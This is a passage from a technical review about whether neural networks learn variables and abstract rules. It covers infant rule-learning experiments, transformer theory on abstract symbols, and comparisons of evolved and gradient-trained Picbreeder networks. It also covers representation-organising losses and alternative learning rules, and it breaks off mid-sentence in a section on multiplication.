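Whether these networks are bad models of people depends on whether people extend rules to new symbols. In 1999 Marcus and his colleagues tested seven-month-old infants. Each infant listened for two minutes to groups of three syllables that followed one pattern, either ABA, as in "ga na ga" and "li ti li", or ABB. The infants then heard new syllables in both patterns, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". They looked longer at a flashing light beside the loudspeaker when the pattern was new to them. Marcus took this to show that they had learned the pattern independently of the syllables.

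The infants could also tell AAB from ABB, so they were not just detecting whether a syllable occurred twice in a row. But *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* points out that every pattern contained a repetition. The infants therefore only needed to notice which syllables matched, and didn't have to produce a new syllable.

Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing the result. In *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 96 infants in four laboratories, using the original patterns, method and recordings. The infants looked equally long at familiar and unfamiliar patterns. *Brief Report*, a preprint, describes 86 infants who had taken part in *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infant rule learning across many laboratories. Researchers tested them with an eye-tracking version of the task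 at 5 to 12 months and again at 11 to 18 months and found no evidence of rule learning.

These results weaken the case that the ability appears so early, which is one reason to think it innate. But equal looking times don't prove that infants missed the pattern, because an infant might notice a change and not care about it. The results also don't affect the derivation about networks or the fact that adults can reverse "S O C" after seeing two examples of reversal with other letters.

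### Shared weights, distributed codes and comparisons

One way to avoid the derivation's result is to make several parts of the network share a weight. Suppose the same weight w connects each of the four inputs to its corresponding output. Examples in which the first three digits vary then train w to be 1, and the network copies the fourth digit correctly even if it was always 0 during training. Marcus considered a similar design, in which a single connection moves along the string one digit at a time. He agreed that it would work, but said it just carries out the symbolic instruction "copy each digit in turn".

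Implementation doesn't count against training, as we saw with Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. But here the designer decided in advance that every digit should get the same treatment, and gradient descent learned only what that treatment was. A transformer also shares weights across positions, but each token in its vocabulary has its own embedding, so this sharing doesn't train the embedding of a token that never occurred in the training data.

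Another reply is to use a distributed code, in which each symbol activates many units and each unit takes part in many symbols. A new symbol might then consist entirely of familiar features. Marcus objected that new items often have new features too, such as one more weight on a balance beam than in any training example. He also objected that distributed codes can become ambiguous when they represent several things at once. If Arthur activates units 1 and 2, Victoria 3 and 4, Penny 1 and 3, and Mike 2 and 4, then Arthur and Victoria together activate the same four units as Penny and Mike.

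These objections are weaker against transformers. An embedding usually has no zeros, so even an unfamiliar token sends signals through weights that training has adjusted. The derivation about inputs that are always 0 therefore doesn't apply to those weights, though they may still treat the new token incorrectly. Transformers also largely avoid the ambiguity, because each token has its own residual stream and the output has a separate score for each token in the vocabulary. But separate scores bring back the problem that each output learns on its own.

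The most important reply is that attention compares tokens with one another. If two unrelated random vectors each have 768 numbers and a length of 1, multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products typically gives a result within about 0.04 of zero. Doing the same with a vector and itself gives exactly 1. A network that can make this comparison can therefore detect that a token has occurred twice, even if training has never changed that token's embedding. In "wo fe wo", it could find that the first and third syllables match without any other information about "wo".

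### When transformers learn a template

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) worked out when this ability to compare is enough. They studied tasks made from templates, which are strings with placeholders, written here as Greek letters. The simplest task has two templates, αα with the label +1 and αβ with the label −1. Different placeholders must stand for different symbols. If training includes AA, BB, AB and BA, a network that has learned the templates should label CC as +1 and CD as −1, even though C and D are new.

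Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a multilayer perceptron can't learn this, however much training data it gets. Suppose it has a separate input unit for each symbol in each place. The units for "C in second place" and "D in second place" were both 0 throughout training, so their outgoing weights still have their random starting values. We could swap the two units without changing anything about training. Over different random starts, the network is therefore as likely to call CD "same" as to call CC "same". This extends Marcus's result, because here the network only has to choose between two familiar labels, not output a new symbol.

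For transformers, they prove the opposite. Their proof uses a kernel model, like Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory, so training changes only the last layer. A perceptron's kernel measures how similar two strings are by counting the places where they have the same symbol. CC has no symbols in common with AA or with AB, so the perceptron can't tell which it resembles. A transformer's kernel also takes account of matches inside each string, which we can write as a grid with a 1 wherever two positions hold the same symbol:

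- AA and CC: rows (1, 1) and (1, 1)
- AB and CD: rows (1, 0) and (0, 1)

The grids don't depend on which symbols the strings contain. CC therefore has almost the same pattern of similarities to the training examples as AA does, and it gets roughly the average label of the examples that follow the αα template. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, for almost any setting of four constants in the architecture, the transformer can separate any finite set of templates in this way, as long as no string fits two of them. With high probability, the error on a string of new symbols is at most

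C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, C is a constant that depends on the task, and δ is the probability we accept that noisy labels will make the bound fail. The diversity, ρ, is 1 divided by the largest share of examples in which any one symbol fills a placeholder, measured within each template. If 100 symbols are equally common and a template has two placeholders, each symbol appears in 2 per cent of its examples, so ρ is 50. With 5,000 symbols, ρ is 2,500 and the second term falls to about a seventh. Repeating the same 100 symbols in more examples reduces only the first term.

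The theorem depends on all three factors: the architecture provides comparisons between symbols, the data are diverse enough to make individual symbols uninformative, and gradient descent learns how to use the comparisons. Gradient descent learns rather little here, because every layer but the last keeps its random starting weights. The theorem is about a very wide one-layer transformer, so it doesn't cover deep transformers in which all the weights are trained. But it does show that Marcus's result about perceptrons doesn't hold for all transformers.

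Real transformers needed surprisingly large amounts of data even for simple templates. Boix-Adserà and colleagues therefore added one trainable number, *a*, to each attention head. The head multiplies *a* by the match between two tokens' vectors and adds the result to their attention score, so it can learn to compare tokens by adjusting a single number. This cut the data needed on some template tasks about tenfold.

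### Why copying a new symbol is harder

A network that answers "same" or "different" is using labels it saw in training, but to complete "wo fe wo, glork frum" with "glork", it must output a symbol that has never been the right answer before. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that transformers can fail at this even in the simplest case, where the input is a single symbol and the network only has to repeat it.

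An attention head copies a token by passing its vector through a matrix of weights. Let the matrix start as M, and suppose that training on A, B and C adds a piece that copies each of them. If A, B, C and D are the symbols' vectors, the matrix turns D into

M D + (A · D) A + (B · D) B + (C · D) C

where the learned pieces have equal strength for simplicity. With long embeddings, A · D, B · D and C · D are all close to 0, so the network treats D almost exactly as it did before training. Each familiar symbol has taught the network to copy that symbol and almost nothing about copying in general. This closely resembles Marcus's case, with directions in activation space in place of individual units.

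Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that as embeddings get longer, early training stops reducing the loss on new symbols, even though it still reduces the training loss. The proof covers only the start of training in a network with just an attention layer. In their experiments, making the network bigger by lengthening its embeddings made it do worse on new symbols.

Their remedy again uses a single number per head, b. They replace the copying matrix M with M + bI, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Training on A raises b, and the same b then copies D. All symbols share b, just as they shared the single weight that copied 50 after training on 2 and 3, so every example of copying trains b.

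Adding both numbers to each head of GPT-2, an early language model, added 288 weights to its 117 million. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection of Wikipedia articles and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. After ordinary training, some heads in the standard GPT-2 also had weights that resembled the added terms. Training on text can therefore move a transformer some way towards general copying without help from the designer.

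This may partly explain why Llama3-70B could complete ABA patterns made of random tokens. Nearly all those tokens had presumably appeared in its training text, so the task wasn't the hardest version of the problem.

### Accidental overlaps between examples

In *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, Guan and Bradic (2026) refine the diversity condition. They study tasks with fixed labels, so their networks never have to output a new symbol. They too train only the last layer, but they use the logistic loss, which is standard for classification, instead of squared error.

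Guan and Bradic divide the trained classifier's score into the score of an ideal classifier that uses only templates and an error due to accidental overlaps in the symbols of training examples. For example, if AB and AC are both in the training data, they look similar partly because both contain A, which has nothing to do with the rule. Guan and Bradic represent these overlaps as a graph. Each point is a training example, coloured by its template, and a line joins any two examples that share a symbol.

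Some pairs of examples overlap more often than others. With 100 equally common symbols, two examples of αα overlap 1 per cent of the time, an example of αα and one of αβ 2 per cent, and two examples of αβ nearly 4 per cent. The diversity is a single number for the whole task, 50, so it doesn't reflect these differences.

Models trained on two datasets with the same symbol frequencies and the same number of overlaps can generalise differently. The overlaps may be spread evenly in one dataset but, in the other, be concentrated on a few examples or join some pairs of templates much more often than others. Guan and Bradic prove that a new string gets the right label, with high probability, if the ideal classifier's margin is larger than the error the overlaps can cause. For example, if the ideal score is 1.2 on the correct side of zero and the overlaps can move it by at most 0.9, it stays at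 least 0.3 on the correct side. A larger vocabulary usually helps because it makes overlaps rarer, but vocabulary size alone doesn't determine whether the margin is larger than the error.

### Swapping roles in transformers and perceptrons

These theorems predict when the right answers should appear, but they don't show whether a fully trained network contains variables. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) looked for variables inside networks they trained from random weights on a version of the ABA task. A typical input is "cup, road, cup, moss, key", and the right answer is "moss". For "cup, road, road, moss, key", the answer is "key". Most of their networks had the 12-layer design of the smallest GPT-2.

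The third word shows which rule applies, so Li and Webb looked there for an internal record of its role. They averaged the activations at that word over 1,000 ABA inputs, and again over 1,000 ABB inputs made from the same words. They then took a new ABA input and, at the third word in every layer at once, subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average. If the network uses the role, its answer should change from "moss" to "key". They call the share of inputs whose answer changes this way the flip rate.

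The flip rate rose with the diversity of the training data, whichever way they varied it:

| What varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training inputs | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50: 0%; 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with a vocabulary of 100 | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens that always kept one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

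The last row gives the clearest evidence that data can make a shortcut work in training. Suppose "cup" and "moss" occur only as A in training, and "road" and "key" only as B. The network can then find the rule for every training input by checking which list the third word is on, without comparing it to the first two. Li and Webb exposed this shortcut by swapping the lists. In "road, cup, road, key, moss", the third word is on the original B list, so the shortcut picks the second of the last two words, "moss", when the right answer is "key".

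Networks with a vocabulary of 100 generalised well to ordinary test inputs in this condition but failed when the roles were reversed. Networks with much larger vocabularies succeeded on the reversed inputs, even when every token had kept one role during training. Only the networks with small vocabularies relied on a learned list of which tokens took which role. Such a list would also have reduced the loss with 10,000 tokens, but each token then occurs less often, so the list is slower to learn.

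Vocabulary size also affects what fraction of the possible inputs a network is trained on. With 50 tokens there are about 11 million possible inputs, and Li and Webb trained on 2 million of them. With 10,000 tokens, 2 million inputs are only about one in ten billion of those possible, so stored answers are almost useless. In small-vocabulary networks, the flip rate eventually rose if training continued long after they had become accurate, a delay that resembles grokking.

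Two of the comparisons changed more than diversity. The task with ten rules used patterns of five tokens, such as ABCBA, while the task with two rules used patterns of three. The networks trained on 200 inputs did badly on new inputs anyway, and their training data contained at most 800 of the 10,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so fewer than one test input in 20,000 would have consisted only of tokens seen in training. With 100,000 inputs, each token appeared about 40 times. The rise in the flip rate therefore reflects both greater variety and more exposure to each token.

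Li and Webb next changed the architecture, using a vocabulary of 10,000. They removed some weight sharing between positions, made queries, keys and values identical, and replaced the usual comparison between queries and keys with a small perceptron. The first two changes left the flip rate at 100 per cent, and the third reduced it to about 90. A multilayer perceptron with no attention also reached 100 per cent in all five runs. It took about 40,000 training steps to become fully accurate, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. The multilayer perceptron's flip rate fell in the same way when tokens kept one role.

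They found similar results on a second task, where inputs such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" call for the answer "tall". When they swapped the networks' internal binding IDs, the flip rate was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of 5 and close to 100 per cent with larger ones. It fell from 100 to 44 per cent when every token kept one role. Transformers and perceptrons both reached 100 per cent.

### Familiar tokens and the limits of the result

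Li and Webb conclude that data diversity is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms, and that the transformer's built-in assumptions are unnecessary. Their results, including a perceptron's success, are compatible with Marcus's claim, which is about symbols the network hasn't been trained on. Li and Webb drew the tokens for each test input afresh from the training vocabulary, and they don't report keeping any tokens out of training. In the successful conditions, then, the networks were applying a rule to new combinations of familiar tokens, which Marcus never denied they could do.

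Their perceptron also differs from his in that it looks up each token in a single table of embeddings, whatever the token's position, and uses the same table to produce its answer. If a word always came first in training, his networks' input unit for that word in second place would be left untrained. In Li and Webb's perceptron, the word has the same trained embedding in both places. This probably helped it with reversed roles, where tokens appeared in positions they had never occupied during training. That success supports the reply about distributed codes, at least for familiar tokens, but it depends on the shared table, which Li and Webb kept in every network they tested.

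A token that never occurred in training would be harder to handle, particularly as an answer. The usual loss lowers the score of every token except the right one, so training only lowers the score of a token that is never right, as it did with the last digit in Marcus's copying task. We could test his claim directly by keeping 1,000 tokens out of training and then having a network complete patterns made only from those tokens. The theory of copying suggests that the standard architecture would do poorly, and that adding the single number b to each head would help.

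The claim that architecture is unnecessary also covers only whether the network keeps a record of a role that the intervention can swap. In both tasks, that record had only two values, and every input had five tokens. The perceptron had a fixed number of positions, so we can't conclude that it would track bindings through a long document. Li and Webb also didn't work out the perceptron's mechanism. Even their transformers only partly matched the language model that Yang and colleagues studied. The transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, but applied the rule by rotating the two candidate words' representations so that the right one ended up where the output could read it.

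The size of the network also mattered. Li and Webb used the same data, with a vocabulary of 50, to compare the usual 12-layer transformer with a 2-layer one with about half a million weights. When the small network first became accurate, its flip rate was already 96 per cent. The large one became accurate much sooner, but its flip rate was 0 at that point, and it took about six and a half times as long to develop the role representation. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

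## Gradient descent and evolution compared on the same outputs

Gradient descent set the weights of nearly all the networks discussed so far, while their data and architecture varied. To see what gradient descent itself contributes, we need networks that produce the same outputs but got their weights another way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Some had evolved on a website where people bred pictures. Kumar and colleagues trained the others with gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The pictures looked identical, but the activations inside the networks were very different.

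### Two ways to draw a pair of eyes

Kumar and colleagues say the trained networks have a fractured entangled representation, or FER. A representation is fractured if the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. It is entangled if parts that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, or UFR, in which the network represents each concept once and keeps independent concepts separate.

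Suppose a network has to draw two eyes, one at x = 0.5 and one at x = −0.5, where x = 0 is the middle of the face. Let bump(u) = max(0, 1 − 5|u|), which is a spot that is brightest at u = 0 and fades to nothing at a distance of 0.2. Here are two ways to compute the brightness at x:

- unified: bump(|x| − 0.5)
- fractured: bump(x − 0.5) + bump(x + 0.5)

Both versions give the same brightness everywhere, so they have the same loss. Changing one 0.5 to 0.6 moves both eyes outwards in the unified version, which keeps the face symmetrical, but moves only one eye in the fractured version. If the same weight also controlled the width of the mouth, the fractured representation would be entangled too.

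Unlike the fractured version, the unified version has a variable for |x|, the distance from the middle. But a network can have variables without being unified. The addition table with two registers had variables, yet it stored all 100 sums separately.

### The Picbreeder networks

Each network on the website, called Picbreeder, receives a pixel's coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. Different units apply different fixed functions to their summed inputs. A sine, for example, makes repeating patterns easy to produce, and a bell curve makes symmetry easy because it gives the same value for x and −x.

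Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. The NEAT algorithm then mutated the parents' networks to make the next generation, and combined them if the user had chosen several. NEAT starts with small networks, and its mutations can add units and connections as well as change weights. Users could also publish a picture for others to continue breeding. They had no set target, so they chose whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

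Every internal unit has an activation at every pixel, so we can view the unit as a picture too by colouring each pixel according to its activation. The picture shows what the unit does for every input in the grid. We can't do this for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs. In the evolved skull network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and persist through the later ones. Separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth.

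When Kumar and colleagues tried to train weights for the evolved network's irregular wiring, gradient descent got stuck on all three attempts. So they rewrote the network as a multilayer perceptron that performs the same computation, with extra units that carry values unchanged through the layers that don't need them. Then they replaced all the weights with random ones and trained the perceptron for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel.

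The trained network drew an effectively identical skull, but most of its units looked like disorderly patchworks, and the skull became symmetrical only at the output layer. Kumar and colleagues considered whether the order might lie along directions that combine many units. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, made the patterns only slightly more organised. A network whose units all used a simpler function, which replaces negative sums with zero, was also disorderly.

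### Changing one weight at a time

In a weight sweep, researchers vary one weight, keep the others fixed and redraw the picture at each value. One weight in the evolved skull network controlled how far the mouth opened, and another made the skull wink. Sweeps in the trained network distorted the skull without producing any recognisable change and nearly always broke its symmetry.

The butterfly networks showed the same contrast. Sweeps of the evolved network changed the butterfly but kept its wings matched, whereas sweeps of the trained network, which had encoded the two wings separately, often made them differ. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swung the stem around the top, while in the trained one, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to print but released the full set. Changing several weights together in random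 directions gave similar results.

This is strong evidence that networks with the same outputs can be organised very differently, and that the loss doesn't reveal the difference. It is weaker evidence that the evolved networks generalise better. Training covered every pixel of the picture, so no unseen inputs were left to test generalisation. A sweep tests how a network responds to changes in its weights, and a network could do badly on this while handling new inputs well.

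The sweeps also favour the evolved networks. Picbreeder's users chose among pictures drawn by mutated networks, so a network had more descendants if changes to its weights tended to produce interesting pictures. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives this as the reason Picbreeder favours such representations. Gradient descent applied no comparable pressure, because its loss depended only on the skull picture produced by the current weights.

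Kumar and colleagues reply that how a network responds to weight changes matters because all later learning consists of changing weights. If almost every small change ruins the skull, it will be hard for the network to learn a second skull from the first. This is plausible, but the skull experiment didn't test it, since neither network was trained on another picture.

### What else differed between the networks

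The comparison held the architecture and the activation functions fixed, but a great deal else differed:

| | Evolved skull | Trained skull |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, units and activation functions | Perceptron equivalent to the evolved network | The same perceptron |
| Starting point | Small network | Full-sized network with random weights |
| What could change | Weights, units and connections | Weights |
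| Guide | People's choices, with no set target | Error compared with the finished skull |
| Earlier pictures | Symmetrical patterns, then faces | Increasingly accurate copies of the skull |

Any of the last four differences could have caused the disorder, so we can't conclude from the skull alone that gradient descent did. Kumar and colleagues limit their claim to "conventional" gradient descent, by which they mean training a fixed architecture towards a single target. They expect other methods, including evolution, to have the same problem when used to reach a single fixed target.

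In 2011 Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards finished Picbreeder pictures, without people selecting images along the way. These networks needed significantly more units and connections than the original networks that drew the same pictures. Extra size doesn't prove that a representation is fractured, but it suggests that the fixed target, or the absence of people, may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. To separate these explanations, we would also need to run gradient descent without a fixed target, and Kumar and colleagues say no such method is established.

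Kumar and colleagues emphasize the order in which features appeared. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical early, between steps 20 and 36 of the lineage, and had eyes and a mouth before they looked like a skull. The skull inherited that symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent had to fit both sides at once and could reduce its error on each side separately. The researchers suspect that language models have a similar problem when they train on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model needs some arithmetic to predict text about calculus, so it may learn a separate version that works only in calculus before it has a general method.

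A direct test would train a network by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors one after another, ending with the skull. If the resulting network were as orderly as the evolved one, the order of learning would be enough to explain that orderliness. Kumar and colleagues didn't run this test, and they doubt that engineers could work out the best order for everything a language model learns.

The trained network also had only one picture to learn from. In Li and Webb's experiments, greater variety in the data led networks to learn a general rule, and Kumar and colleagues raise a similar possibility for skulls. If a network had to draw many different skulls, representing symmetry once might be more efficient, or the network might learn more fragments instead. Kumar and colleagues' description of the training also doesn't mention weight decay, without which Nanda and colleagues' modular addition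 network memorised its training data instead of generalising.

### Wiring and depth

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept gradient descent and varied the architecture. In one experiment, they gave a layered perceptron the evolved networks' sparse wiring, set the weights on those connections to new random values and trained them. The networks became partly organised, and many units developed symmetrical patterns. But this depended on the training settings, and training never reached the evolved solution, although the architecture could represent it.

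They also tried removing duplicate units from a fully connected network. Their method compares the activation patterns of all the units in a layer. When two patterns are very similar, it removes one of the units at random, trains the rest further and repeats. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer patterns with more consistent symmetry. Other pruning methods that kept the same number of weights didn't produce patterns as orderly, so the choice of connections mattered as well as their number.

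To measure the effect, Do and colleagues changed each non-zero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights for which it did, so 72 out of 343 would give 0.21. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. Removing duplicates always gave a score above 0, and a better optimiser raised the score.

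Adding or removing up to three layers also changed the score, which peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell quickly on either side. Since gradient descent stayed the same, this is good evidence that architecture affects how fragmented the result is.

However, the score is a crude measure of organisation. A weight that barely affects the picture passes as easily as one that neatly opens the mouth, so a high score could just mean that the network is robust. Like the weight sweeps, the score also rewards something that Picbreeder's users had been selecting for.

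### Rewarding regular activations

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed what gradient descent rewards. They add a second network, which they call a unified factored organiser, to the one being trained. The organiser is an autoencoder. It compresses the main network's activations into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct them. The main network's loss is then

total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

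where λ sets how much the reconstruction counts. The main network can reduce this loss by making its activations easier to compress. The method rescales the activations first, so shrinking them all towards zero doesn't help.

The organiser learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best. If it learned to reconstruct all of them, it would adapt to disorderly activations and stop discouraging them. The remaining activations still add to the main network's loss, which pushes the main network to change them.

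Sheppard and colleagues tried this on the butterfly. In one version, the organiser had to compress each unit's activations over all 65,536 pixels into two numbers. The main network still drew the butterfly, though the small body was less accurate. Its units were more often symmetrical than those of an ordinary trained network. The results varied with the random starting weights, and badly chosen settings produced poor copies.

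Regular activations aren't necessarily unified, though. Many units in this version had nearly the same pattern, and Kumar and colleagues count redundancy as part of fracture. Sheppard and colleagues judged the butterfly networks by looking at their units and report no weight sweeps, so we don't know whether changing a single weight could move both wings together.

There is also no settled way to measure the disorder. Sheppard and colleagues cite an undergraduate thesis by Kevin Xu (2026) that applies total variation to the activations of such networks. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so patchy patterns tend to score high. It doesn't detect symmetry by itself. The symmetrical row 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 scores 4, while the asymmetrical row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 scores 1.

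Sheppard and colleagues got clearer numbers from division modulo 97, where 3 divided by 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the 9,312 possible problems and recorded when each network got at least 99 per cent of the other half right. The fastest version of the organiser compressed attention. It took the share that one position in the problem gives another and compressed how that share varied across problems. Each row below summarises eight runs with the same weight decay:

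| Added to weight decay | Median steps to generalise | Runs that generalised within 150,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 | 8 |
| Organiser that learns selectively | 8,000 | 8 |
| Organiser that learns from everything | 38,000 | 8 |
| Organiser with fixed random weights | None | 1 |

The selective organiser reduced the median number of steps to generalise by a factor of about 12. Results from the other two organisers show that selective learning accounts for much of the gain, and that a random obstacle to complex activations can prevent generalisation altogether. Without weight decay, the selective organiser reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but two of its eight runs failed to generalise within four million steps.

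Each step takes more computation with an organiser, because a second network has to be trained and run, so an organiser reduces computing time by less than it reduces the number of steps. Sheppard and colleagues also tuned the organisers by trial and error, but chose a weight decay that made the baseline generalise at around 100,000 steps. A different weight decay might have narrowed the gap between the baseline and the networks with organisers.

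The organiser reduced disorder in these experiments even though they kept gradient descent, a fixed target and a fixed architecture, and involved no human selection, so none of those conditions makes disorder inevitable. The more likely problem is that the usual loss doesn't constrain the network's internal organisation, and training from random weights tends to produce a fragmented solution. The organiser's success doesn't explain why the evolved skull was orderly, because Picbreeder had no organiser, and the organiser could reduce disorder without reversing its original cause.

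On division, ordinary training also found a general solution without an organiser. All eight networks with weight decay alone generalised, as did all eight with neither weight decay nor an organiser, though far more slowly. In this case, the organiser changed how soon a general solution appeared.

### Is there a fractured representation in language models?

Kumar and colleagues give several examples from language models. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three trials. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. They infer that GPT-3 used different methods for stationery and animals. GPT-4 got both questions right.

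In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list and leave the others unchanged. It failed at the same task with the words of a sentence that began "I am", because when it replaced "I" it also changed "am" to "are" or "were". It could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one.

All of these failures are consistent with a fractured representation, but they have other possible explanations. GPT-4o might have a single general procedure for replacing items that its tendency to write grammatical English overrides, much as content can override logical form in the syllogisms that Beckmann and Queloz discuss. The extra thumb might depend on which pictures of hands were in the model's training data.

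Correct answers don't settle the question either. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 could count correctly and still use many separate methods, just as the trained network drew a perfect skull despite its fractured representation. They are right, which makes their hypothesis hard to test by asking models questions. A better test would be to find the components that count pencils and check whether they also count chickens. Exoo and colleagues did something similar when they found that a network used a single circuit to add both plain numbers and variables. Their result shows that gradient descent doesn't always fracture a concept across contexts.

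The evidence from newer models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 did 18.3 per cent worse at following instructions when the prompts were changed but kept the same meaning. They also cite studies that found orderly structures for counting, weekdays and colours inside language models. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and rarer ones in fragments. That would fit the results on data diversity, but nobody has shown it for a large model.

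Nobody has yet shown that an organiser helps a language model. Sheppard and colleagues tested only small networks on small problems with fixed-length inputs. The version that gave the 12-fold saving needs a separate place for every possible input, which is impossible for ordinary text. The version that compresses a whole layer's activations for one input at a time would be easier to scale up.

### The analogy with natural selection

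Some people have proposed a more general reason why evolution should produce broader mechanisms than gradient descent. Evolution makes random changes and keeps those that help over a whole lifetime. A general ability, such as learning, helps every time the animal uses it, so selection for it is strong. Gradient descent averages small adjustments, each of which improves performance on one training example. On this view, it favours local fixes and misses changes that would help little on any one example but a lot across many situations.

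The averaging weakens this argument. Suppose that raising one weight would reduce the loss at a rate of 1 on each of 100 examples, while raising another would do so on only one of them. The average rates are 1 and 0.01, so plain gradient descent changes the widely useful weight 100 times as much. But it can't jump to a general mechanism whose parts are useless until they are all in place. Random mutation could in principle, but this becomes very unlikely when many parts have to change together.

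The argument also doesn't fit the skull comparison well. Kumar and colleagues computed each update from all the pixels in the picture. Picbreeder's users also judged whole pictures, but they weren't selecting for success across a lifetime of tasks.

Critics reply that natural selection doesn't usually produce general intelligence. Life consisted of single cells for roughly its first two billion years, and most evolved intelligence is still narrow. If people are the exception, their existence shows that evolution can produce a general learner, but it is little evidence of whether evolution tends to do so.

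Another reply is that gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Evolution shaped the brain's basic instincts and its ability to learn, but each person acquires particular knowledge and skills during life. The person who proposed the argument accepted this comparison, and added that what people learn in a lifetime also looks rather like a fragmented bag of heuristics.

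## What changes when the learning procedure changes

The skull comparison changed several things at once. Other studies keep the architecture fixed and change one part of the learning procedure, such as the weight-update rule or the training signal.

### Five learning rules for one small network

In 2020, Cao, Summerfield and Saxe, in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, compared rules that differ only in the values of two numbers. Their network had eight inputs, one for each item (oak, pine, robin, salmon and so on), 32 internal units, and 15 outputs for properties such as being able to fly. With W₁ and W₂ for the two sets of weights, the network computes

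h = W₁x and ŷ = W₂h

where x is the input, h the internal activations and ŷ the output. To learn, it also sends a signal back from the outputs to the internal units. It does this once with its own output and once with the right answer, y:

h_free = W₁x + γW₂ᵀŷ

h_clamped = W₁x + γW₂ᵀy

Here W₂ᵀ stands for the second set of weights used in reverse, and γ sets the strength of the feedback. The changes to the weights, before multiplying by the learning rate, are

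change in W₂ = y h_clampedᵀ − ŷ h_freeᵀ

change in W₁ = W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ

An expression like y hᵀ is a grid of products, as in Smolensky's scheme. As γ approaches 0, the two internal states become the same and the rule becomes gradient descent. At γ = 1, the rule is contrastive Hebbian learning. It strengthens connections between units that are active together when the answer is right, and weakens connections between units that are active together when the network produces its own answer. At γ = −1, the feedback inhibits the internal units, roughly as in predictive coding, a theory in which higher layers cancel the activity they can predict.

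A second number, η, adds a Hebbian term, which ignores the right answer. When η is positive, the weight w from input xᵢ to internal unit h also changes by

ηh(xᵢ − hw)

This strengthens connections between units that are active together, and the subtraction keeps w from growing without limit. When η is negative, the rule is anti-Hebbian and the change is ηhxᵢ / (1 + ‖w‖²), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights into that unit.

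Take a network with one unit in each layer, an input of 1, weights of 0.5 and 1, and a target of 1. Its output is 0.5. With η at 0, the same example produces these changes:

| Rule | γ | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Near 0 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Contrastive Hebbian | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Approximate predictive coding | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Networks trained with most of the learning rules that Cao and colleagues tried eventually reproduced every property of every item, but their internal activations differed from rule to rule. Inhibitory feedback emphasised broad distinctions, such as plants against animals, while strong positive feedback emphasised narrow ones, such as oak against pine. With a strong Hebbian term, the internal activations did not reflect the hierarchy of categories at all.

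These differences affected how the networks generalized from a new fact. Cao and colleagues taught a network that an oak has a new property, changing only the weights into one new output, and then checked which other items the network gave the property to. Suppose one network represents oak as (1, 0.5) and pine as (1, −0.5), while another represents them as (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1). With suitable output weights, both networks can give the same answers about all the old properties. The new weights grow in the direction of oak's vector. When oak scores 1 on the new property, pine scores (1 − 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.6 in the first network and (0.04 − 1) / (0.04 + 1) = −0.92 in the other.

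After gradient descent, the real network's inferences followed the hierarchy. With γ = 1 and a slight anti-Hebbian term, they did not, because the network learned opposed representations for neighbouring items such as oak and pine. This is clear evidence that the update rule can affect generalisation even when the training error is the same. We can learn little about variables from it, since the network was linear and had no slot that could hold different values.

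### Multiplying with the working written out

Changing the training signal had a much larger effect in a study of multiplication. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers from random weights to multiply two four-digit numbers. After ordinary training on problems and answers, a 2-layer and a 12-layer network both got only about 1 per cent of the products right, although around 80 per cent of the digits were correct. The smaller network did just as badly on its 80,800 training problems, so it hadn't memorised the answers either.

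The middle digits are the hard part. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ in one number and bⱼ in the other. The total for place k is

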